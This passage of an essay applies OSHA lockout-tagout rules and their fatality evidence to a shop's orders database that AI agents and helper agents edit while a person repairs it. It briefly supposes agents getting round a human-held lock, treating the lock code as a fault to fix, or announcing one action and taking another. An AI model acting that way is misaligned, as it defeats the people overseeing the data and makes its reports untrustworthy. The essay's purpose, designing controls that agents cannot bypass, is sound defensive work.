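Similarly, a mechanic in a factory may take a battery drill into a locked-out machine. The drill has its own power, which the lock on the disconnect switch doesn't affect, and the mechanic is responsible for it. Nobody puts a padlock on the group lockbox for the drill. The comparison is only partial, because the assistant can choose its actions in a way a drill can't, so it needs limits on what it does during the work as well as a sponsor.

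If agents do a whole repair with no person taking part, a lease is enough.

### Helper agents

Coding agents often start other agents to work on parts of a task. Suppose Ruth's assistant splits its batch among four helpers, each with 50 orders. If they use its account, all five agents appear in the database as one user, and Ruth may think only one agent is in there.

The pass still limits the damage. The marks are attached to the orders rather than to the agent, so five agents can change no more than one could, and none of them can change an order twice. When Ruth leaves, the database blocks all five. A limit inside the assistant's own program would be weaker, because each helper might start with a fresh copy of it.

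By default, helpers should only read and propose changes. If one has to make changes, Ruth should let it in herself under its own account, because the assistant shouldn't be able to let others in. OSHA similarly bars people from attaching a lock for somebody else. Approving four helpers means four prompts on her phone. If a repair needed forty, her approval would become meaningless, so the work should go through the table of proposed totals, where the number of agents doesn't matter.

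The lock doesn't limit what helpers read. A helper running on another company's computers may copy customers' names and addresses there, and preventing this requires separate controls.

### Agents run by other companies

When an outside firm services machines at a plant, OSHA requires the plant's employer and the contractor to tell each other about their lockout procedures. The plant's employer must also make sure that its own staff understand and obey the restrictions in the contractor's procedure. OSHA explained in 1989 that without this coordination, each group of workers could endanger the other even while following its own rules.

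Several commenters wanted contractors to adopt the plant's procedure. OSHA refused because it thought that people work more safely with a procedure they know, and that full compatibility between firms would be difficult, if not impossible. Instead it suggested questions for the plant to ask about the contractor's procedure, and these apply fairly well to a software supplier's agents.

Suppose the invoicing software belongs to an outside vendor, and one of the vendor's engineers corrects the invoices in place of Tomas, with help from the vendor's own agent. She joins the lock under her own name and sponsors her agent, like anyone else. Before that, the shop asks the vendor:

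| OSHA's question about a contractor | The shop's question to the vendor |
|---|---|
| Does it notify affected employees as thoroughly as the plant does? | Will it tell the agents' owners at the shop before its engineer starts? |
| Does it identify every energy isolating device? | Which accounts can its agents use, including those for support and backups? |
| Do the plant's employees recognize and respect its locks? | Do the shop's agents stop when the vendor's system reports a lock? |
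| Does it allow for stored energy building up again? | Do its servers queue refused changes and retry them? |
| Does it notify people and check the equipment before startup? | Who decides when its agents may resume, and what do they check? |

OSHA's reason for letting contractors keep their own procedures applies only partly to agents. A worker may fall back on habit under pressure, while an agent can follow a new instruction immediately. But an agent that doesn't recognize the HUMAN-LOCK code may treat it as a fault to fix. The vendor should therefore make its agents stop when they meet the code, but may otherwise keep its own methods. The table rejects the agents' changes even if they don't stop, so protecting the shop's data doesn't depend on the vendor.

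Coordination has to work in both directions, because the payment company's engineers may one day repair their own records by hand, and the shop's billing agent would then need to keep away from them. OSHA makes each employer responsible for its own workers regardless of what the other does. Likewise, the shop should be responsible for what its billing agent does on the payment company's system, and shouldn't assume that a change is safe because that system accepted it.

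Most outside agents will have no part in the repair. A delivery firm's agent that marks the shop's orders as shipped, for example, is closer to an affected employee than to a contractor. But the shop can't pause it, inspect its queue or phone its owner as easily as it can with the clean-up agent. If the firm's servers save 300 refused updates during the repair, all of them may arrive at 11:56.

The lock's number can catch these late updates, as long as the firm's agent gets the number when it reads an order and sends it back with the update. The shop's own service shouldn't add the number on arrival, even though that would save the firm work, because an update based on the unrepaired order would then carry the latest number, 43, and the table would accept it.

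## When lockout is not used: exceptions, cost and the injury record

Locking a table properly takes time. Ruth spends ten minutes before her repair clearing old jobs and testing the lock, and a few more at the end releasing it. That is reasonable for a 90-minute repair, but someone correcting one misspelled customer name would spend far longer on the lock than on the correction. OSHA had the same problem with machines and exempted some kinds of work, as long as something else protects the worker.

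### Jobs that OSHA exempts

The broadest exception covers small jobs during production. OSHA exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and similar servicing if they are routine, repetitive and integral to using the machine for production, and if the employer protects the worker effectively in some other way.

OSHA's 1989 notice uses a table saw to show when lockout applies. A worker who adjusts a board while the guard covers the blade is doing production work and doesn't need a lock. Taking off the guard to reach in and free a jammed piece of wood is servicing, so the lockout rule applies. The worker can avoid lockout by freeing the wood with a special tool that keeps hands away from the blade. ISHN's *LOTO standard exemptions can save time if followed correctly* lists other alternatives, including remote devices, interlocked guards and switches that only the worker controls. In each case another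 safeguard protects the worker, who doesn't have to stop the line for every adjustment.

OSHA wrote its exceptions for machines, so applying them to software goes beyond its rule. The simplest case is briefly reading data. When Ruth looks up an order, she changes nothing, and if an agent alters the order a second later, only her lookup is wasted. Marking an order as shipped would also qualify, because clerks do it all day, the shop can't operate without it, and their screen works like the guard on the saw by changing one order at a time and rejecting impossible values.

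Ruth's repair meets none of OSHA's conditions. It is a one-off job outside normal selling, and she types commands directly into the database, bypassing the checks on the clerks' screen. A manual change isn't minor just because it is quick, since one mistyped command can change every order in the table in a second.

Unplugged equipment is also exempt, but Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, stresses that the whole standard applies if the plug is not under the worker's exclusive control. The counterpart for Ruth is a copy of the 1,200 orders in a database that only she can log in to, where no agent can interfere with them. A copy on a test server that the coding agent also uses would not be exempt, because the agent could change it.

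Under a related exception, employers don't need a written procedure for a very simple machine that meets eight conditions, including a single, easily identified energy source, no dangerous stored energy, one lock that shuts everything down and no past accidents from an unexpected start. A private copy would probably meet the equivalent conditions, but the orders table would not, because it has nine routes.

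The rarest exception is the hot tap, in which workers weld a new connection onto a pipeline that is still under pressure. Shutting down a gas main to add a branch could cut off gas to a whole town. To use this exception, the employer must show that continuous service is essential, that a shutdown is impractical, and that documented procedures and special equipment give workers proven protection.

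Some services can't stop for a migration either. Suppose the shop decides to store all its totals in cents, deliberately this time. Converting the column in one step would break every program that still expects dollars. Engineers often work in stages instead:

1. Add a second column for cents.
2. Change every program, including the agents, to write both columns.
3. Fill in the old orders a few hundred at a time.
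4. Change the programs to read the new column.
5. Delete the old column.

The agents can keep working throughout because each stage leaves the table usable by both old and new programs. A good migration tool, the equivalent of the special welding equipment, works in small batches and gives up if it has to wait more than a few seconds for a table lock. An ambulance dispatch service could justify weeks of such work. Ruth's repair wouldn't qualify for this exception, because being unable to mark 1,200 orders as shipped for an hour and a half only inconveniences the clerks.

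### A start that gives warning

OSHA's rule covers servicing in which an "unexpected" start could injure someone. General Motors relied on that word in a dispute over three machines that workers serviced without locking out the power at its parts plants in Vandalia and Dayton, Ohio.

General Motors won its appeal at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which later ruled against Exelon. OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. General Motors Corporation, Delco Chassis Division* (1995) describes machines surrounded by electronic gates that stopped them when opened. Restarting took eight to twelve steps, with alarms or visible movement along the way. At one press, someone had to close the gates and push the start button, and then a robot had to find its home position, collect the parts and load them before the press could move. Anyone working on the press would notice and have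 plenty of time to get clear.

An appeals court upheld the decision in *Reich v. General Motors Corporation* (Norris, 1996). Norris, writing for the court, reasoned that a machine can't start unexpectedly if it can't start without first alerting the worker. The government wanted "unexpected" to mean "unplanned". Norris objected that this would bring virtually every machine under the rule, and that OSHA could rewrite the rule if it wanted that.

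The commission had split two to one. Its chairman, Weisberg, dissented because a warning leaves the machine connected to power and makes the worker's safety depend partly on other people. He thought the rule was meant to keep workers from having to jump clear when a colleague began a restart. He also doubted that OSHA could inspect enough workplaces to judge every employer's substitute for a lock.

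One of the three machines had already injured a worker. She was trying to free a jammed joint when a greasing unit cycled and struck her forearm with grease, and she had to have it removed at a hospital. A union safety representative who investigated said she had followed the procedure, but GM's engineer said she must have entered without using the gate. The judge believed the engineer. He added that if she had bypassed the gate, she would have known the machine could start at any moment, so a start could not have been unexpected. By that reasoning, the rule does not protect workers who skip the safety system, which is one of the most common mistakes they make.

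OSHA then told its inspectors not to issue citations in comparable cases. *Enforcement of 29 C.F.R. 1910.147, the Control of Hazardous Energy (LOTO)* (Miles, 1996), a memo OSHA has since archived, listed what they should examine when an employer relies on warnings. Inspectors were to compare the time between the warning and startup with the time the worker needs to get clear. They were also to consider how easily someone could bypass the system, whether it could fail, and whether this particular worker could hear or see the signal, since a nearsighted mechanic, for example, might miss a movement across the room.

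OSHA later proposed deleting "unexpected" from the rule, but the word is still there. IEC Insights (2021), a trade magazine for electrical contractors, objected that the agency was overruling a court through a process meant for minor, uncontroversial changes. *Why Did OSHA Propose to Remove the Principle of "Unexpected Energization"*, a commentary by the law firm Keller and Heckman, took a middle position. The firm had not advised relying on warnings alone, and thought the GM decisions made more sense as a defense of reliable safety circuits.

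### An agent that announces its next action

Suppose the billing agent posts a message at 10:40 saying that at 10:45 it will correct any orders that don't match their invoices. The questions in Miles's memo help show whether Ruth still needs a lock.

The most important difference is that Ruth can't move her work out of the agent's way. A GM worker can step clear of the machine, but the 600 orders Ruth has corrected stay in the table, and the agent will overwrite them. To protect them, she has to be able to stop the agent.

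She might also miss the message, because at 10:40 she may be reading payment records or talking to the payment company. If every agent announced every action, the clean-up queue alone would send her 40 messages.

An agent's warning is also less reliable than the one GM's robot gave, because the robot couldn't load the press without visibly moving. A language model can announce one thing and do another, or act without announcing anything. Going by Gamage's results, an instruction to announce might outlast an instruction to stay away. But the queued jobs run without a model, so nothing would announce them unless someone had programmed the queue to do so.

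The database could give a warning that no agent can skip by holding each agent's change for 20 minutes, notifying Ruth, and then applying the change unless she objects. Her batches take 15 minutes, so she would normally see the notice in time, but if she missed it, the change would go through. The company could instead require her approval for each change, but that would be a human-held lock with a way to request exceptions.

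Announcements are enough for work that can wait or be restarted. For example, an analyst running a sales report can let the billing agent finish and then rerun the report.

### Whether the rule reduced deaths

In 1989 OSHA expected its lockout-tagout rule to prevent 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries that would have kept workers off the job and 31,900 less serious ones. To estimate the deaths prevented, OSHA assumed that the rule would stop 85 percent of those caused by hazardous energy.

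In *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (2007), Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues tested this against US death records from 1980 to 2001. No cause-of-death code identifies lockout accidents, so they counted all 3,323 machinery deaths in manufacturing. Earlier research had attributed between 43 and 76 percent of machinery deaths to a failure to control energy. For comparison, the 2007 study used machinery deaths in construction, which the rule doesn't cover, and manufacturing deaths from other causes.

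| Average yearly change in the death rate | 1980–1989 | 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery deaths in manufacturing | +0.15% | −4.59% |
| Machinery deaths in construction | −1.08% | −4.53% |
| Other deaths in manufacturing | −2.93% | −2.71% |

Machinery deaths fell almost as fast in construction, without the rule, as they did in manufacturing, so the manufacturing figures alone are not good evidence that the rule worked. After the researchers adjusted for long-term trends, economic output and changes in the workforce, they estimated the rule's effect at about seven extra deaths a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

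Under OSHA's assumptions, the rule should have prevented 64 to 113 machinery deaths a year in manufacturing, where such deaths averaged 175 a year before it. The researchers estimated that they had a 50 to 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Their study is therefore good evidence against OSHA's forecast, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

Seong and Mendeloff (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections of the Benefits of New Safety Standards*, examined six later safety standards, not including lockout, and found that OSHA also appeared to have overestimated the deaths each would prevent. The overestimates were worst for rules that emphasized training. For a 1990 rule on electrical work, OSHA reached its forecast partly by assuming that 85 percent of electrical injuries did not come from human error and that regulation could therefore prevent them.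 But the rule's main cost was training, and Seong and Mendeloff found it hard to see how training would help unless human error had caused many of the injuries.

OSHA reviewed the lockout rule in 2000 and kept it unchanged. The steelworkers' union reported a 55 percent fall in lockout deaths over seven years at ten steel companies. The review is unclear about the car industry. Its summary gives reductions of 20 to 55 percent across the two industries since the rule, but its main text describes a decline of 20 percent a year among car workers, which would come to more than 80 percent over eight years. Bulzacchelli and colleagues pointed out that the car industry's data began only after the rule, and that the steel figures gave lockout deaths only as a share of all deaths.

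OSHA's third piece of evidence was a study of wood products workers in Maine. It compared 157 injured workers with 251 uninjured ones and found that the injured workers were three times less likely to work somewhere with a lockout program. OSHA acknowledged that this was only an association. A company with a lockout program is probably careful about other things too.

Bulzacchelli and colleagues suggested that some employers already used lockout before 1990 and that many others ignored the rule afterwards. Lockout itself may therefore work much better than the legal requirement to use it.

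### Locks that failed and locks nobody applied

Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues read OSHA's summaries of 592 accidents, which killed 624 people between 1984 and 1997, to find out what went wrong in each (*Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing*, 2008).

| What the summary shows | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to lock out | 348 | 58.8% |
| Probably nobody tried | 55 | 9.3% |
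| Someone tried, but made a mistake | 31 | 5.2% |
| Workers controlled the energy, but something mechanical failed | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear | 151 | 25.5% |

Excluding unclear cases, 403 of 441 accidents happened without a lockout attempt, and 38 happened despite an attempt or other energy controls. Bulzacchelli and colleagues took this as a sign that lockout prevents deaths when people use it properly.

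That inference depends on how often workers use lockout. If they locked out half of all repairs, these figures would make an unlocked repair about 11 times as dangerous as a locked one. If they locked out only one repair in ten, the two would be almost equally dangerous. Parker, Yamin and colleagues noted in *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (2015) that nobody had data on how widely manufacturers had adopted lockout programs, so the true ratio is unknown.

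The count is more useful for showing where lockout fails. Workers usually died because nobody applied a lock, and seldom because one gave way. The rule changed this very little. Nobody attempted lockout in 59.6 percent of the accidents before 1990 and in 57.2 percent afterwards.

Many of the victims were doing small jobs, and 166 of the 592 accidents (28 percent) happened during cleaning or unjamming. The dead included 104 machine operators and other production workers, almost as many as the 107 maintenance and repair workers. But the summaries gave no occupation for 44 percent of victims. OSHA would class many production workers as affected employees, who learn the purpose of lockout but not how to carry it out.

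Lack of equipment doesn't explain much of this. Parker and colleagues assessed 160 small metalworking businesses and gave them an average score of 88 percent for switches that could take a lock, but only 8 percent for lockout procedures posted at the machines. OSHA requires written procedures but doesn't require employers to post them, so some shops may have kept theirs in an office. After a year of visits and advice from insurance safety consultants, the average score for posted procedures rose to 33 percent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

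Parker and colleagues also counted 2,040 federal lockout citations in 2014 at manufacturers with fewer than 250 employees. These made up 9 percent of those firms' citations, and only the rules on informing workers about hazardous chemicals led to more. Citations depend on which workplaces OSHA inspects, so they don't show how common violations are. The count is also more than ten years old, but it is consistent with the other evidence that employers often have the means to lock out a machine and don't do it.

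Ruth's company could make the same mistake. It could build the human-held lock and test it carefully, and then on a busy morning an engineer could open a database window and start editing a table without setting the lock. The table would accept the changes as usual, so nothing would remind the engineer to set it.

Opening one of the gates at GM stopped the machine, so workers who went in that way didn't have to remember a separate step. The database could likewise refuse manual changes to existing orders from a personal account unless the account's owner has placed a lock, and the error message could include an option to place one. Clerks wouldn't notice, because their changes go through the order service.

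The company would need a counterpart to the minor-servicing exception, or engineers would resent the rule and look for ways around it. It could let a person change up to five orders in one short transaction without a lock. It should also count each person's changes over the day, or someone could split a 1,200-order repair into 240 small ones.

### What locking costs

OSHA's 2000 review found that the rule did not impose a significant burden on small businesses. Most commenters, including groups representing small firms, wanted more help with compliance and did not ask OSHA to reopen the rule.

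Ruth's company can estimate its own costs. If preparing and releasing a lock takes 15 minutes and the company makes 250 manual repairs a year, locking takes about 62 hours, or roughly eight working days. It is worth that time if

chance of interference × cost of the damage > cost of locking.

Suppose it takes five hours to put right a repair that an agent has spoiled. A lock that takes 15 minutes then saves time on average if agents would spoil more than one in 20 unlocked repairs. Without a lock, the billing agent would almost certainly spoil Ruth's 90-minute repair, because it runs every hour. On a table that agents hardly ever touch, the chance might be one in 1,000, and the lock would take 50 times as much time as it saves.

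The company can lower the threshold by automating the preparation. If a program suspends the agents' schedules, cancels old jobs and runs the trial changes in two minutes, the lock is worth using even when the chance of interference is only one in 150. Automation would probably also do more than another training session to get engineers to use the lock.

These figures measure only staff time. A $4,000 refund sent to the wrong customer costs more than five hours of an engineer's work, and a deleted database may cost much more. The clerks' lost time counts against lockout.

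### Removing the hazard first

The hierarchy of controls, which Hillel Wayne applied to the database he deleted, starts with eliminating the hazard and ends with protecting people from whatever remains. The table gives examples of software methods that fit each level reasonably well.

| Level | In a factory | For the orders table |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | A machine that workers never have to reach into | Repair a private copy |
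| Substitute something safer | A weaker power source | Agents propose changes, and a person makes them |
| Engineering controls | Guards and interlocks | One database transaction, or a human-held lock |
| Administrative controls | Procedures, warnings and schedules | A scheduled window |
| Protective equipment | Helmets and gloves | Detecting and undoing the damage afterwards |

Lockout belongs to two of these levels, because a padlock on a switch is an engineering control but a person has to follow a procedure to put it there. The accident records show that people often don't follow it. Bulzacchelli and colleagues recommended designing machines so that workers have less contact with moving parts, because this protection doesn't depend on anyone following a procedure each time. They accepted that some close contact will probably always be necessary.

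Ruth can eliminate one hazard by changing the order of her work. The billing agent overwrites her corrections because the invoices still show the old totals. If each batch corrected 200 orders and their invoices in the same transaction, the agent would find that they matched in its 10:45 run and leave them unchanged. The clean-up jobs and the coding agent would still be hazards.

Repairing a copy removes nearly all of the danger from agents. Ruth copies the 1,200 orders and their invoices, spends her 90 minutes repairing the copy, and writes the corrected totals back in a single transaction that takes a few seconds. The transaction updates an order's total only if it still matches the one she copied, and it changes no other column, so a cancellation or new delivery address entered at 10:20 is kept. This is often better than a lock for this kind of repair, because agents never find a half-finished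 repair in the live table.

However, the wrong totals stay in use until 11:30. If a customer cancels a $40 order at 10:30 and the billing agent refunds it at 10:45, the customer receives $4,000. A lock could stop that refund, so locking is better when other programs might act on the damaged data. It is also better when a fault appears only on the live system, or when the company doesn't want another copy of its customers' details.

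For a repair that takes a few seconds or minutes, a single transaction without a copy is better than a human-held lock, because the database does the locking and nobody can forget it. For a 90-minute repair, the problems of a long transaction usually outweigh that advantage.

Having agents propose changes instead of making them suits work where there are few changes and a wrong one would do a lot of damage. If the billing agent had sent its 600 changes to its owner at 10:45, the owner would probably have noticed the problem. But someone would have to review the agent's proposals every hour of the year to prevent trouble during a few repairs. When there are many routine changes, a lock during repairs takes less work.

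Detecting conflicts afterwards adds the least overhead when nothing goes wrong. A common method gives each order a version number that rises with every change. The database accepts a change only if the number is the same as when the program read the order, so it rejects changes based on old information. This wouldn't stop the billing agent, which reads the corrected order and its current number at 10:45, then makes the wrong decision from up-to-date data.

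Ruth's running total would catch the damage, and she could then undo it. This works well if conflicts are rare and the company can undo them, for example when two people edit the same product description. It is a poor choice when an agent's change leads to a payment or an email, because restoring the table doesn't reverse either.

A scheduled window is best for work that people can plan, such as a yearly archive of old orders. If every agent's schedule leaves Sunday from 2:00 to 4:00 a.m. free, nobody has to place a lock at short notice, and few customers notice the interruption. A window doesn't suit urgent repairs, since the shop can't leave $4,000 totals until Sunday. On its own, it is only a tag, because someone who starts the coding agent at 2:30 may not know about it. The company can set the database to reject agents' changes during the window, but an automatic end at 4:00 has the same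 weakness as a lease. Anyone doing manual work in the window should therefore still place a lock, though it will rarely block anything.

On the morning of the bad release, Ruth should combine two of these methods. She locks the 1,200 orders at 9:50 so that no agent acts on their totals, corrects a copy, and writes all the corrections back in one transaction at 11:30. If the lock fails at 10:45, the table is still as the release left it, and the agents have none of her corrections to overwrite.
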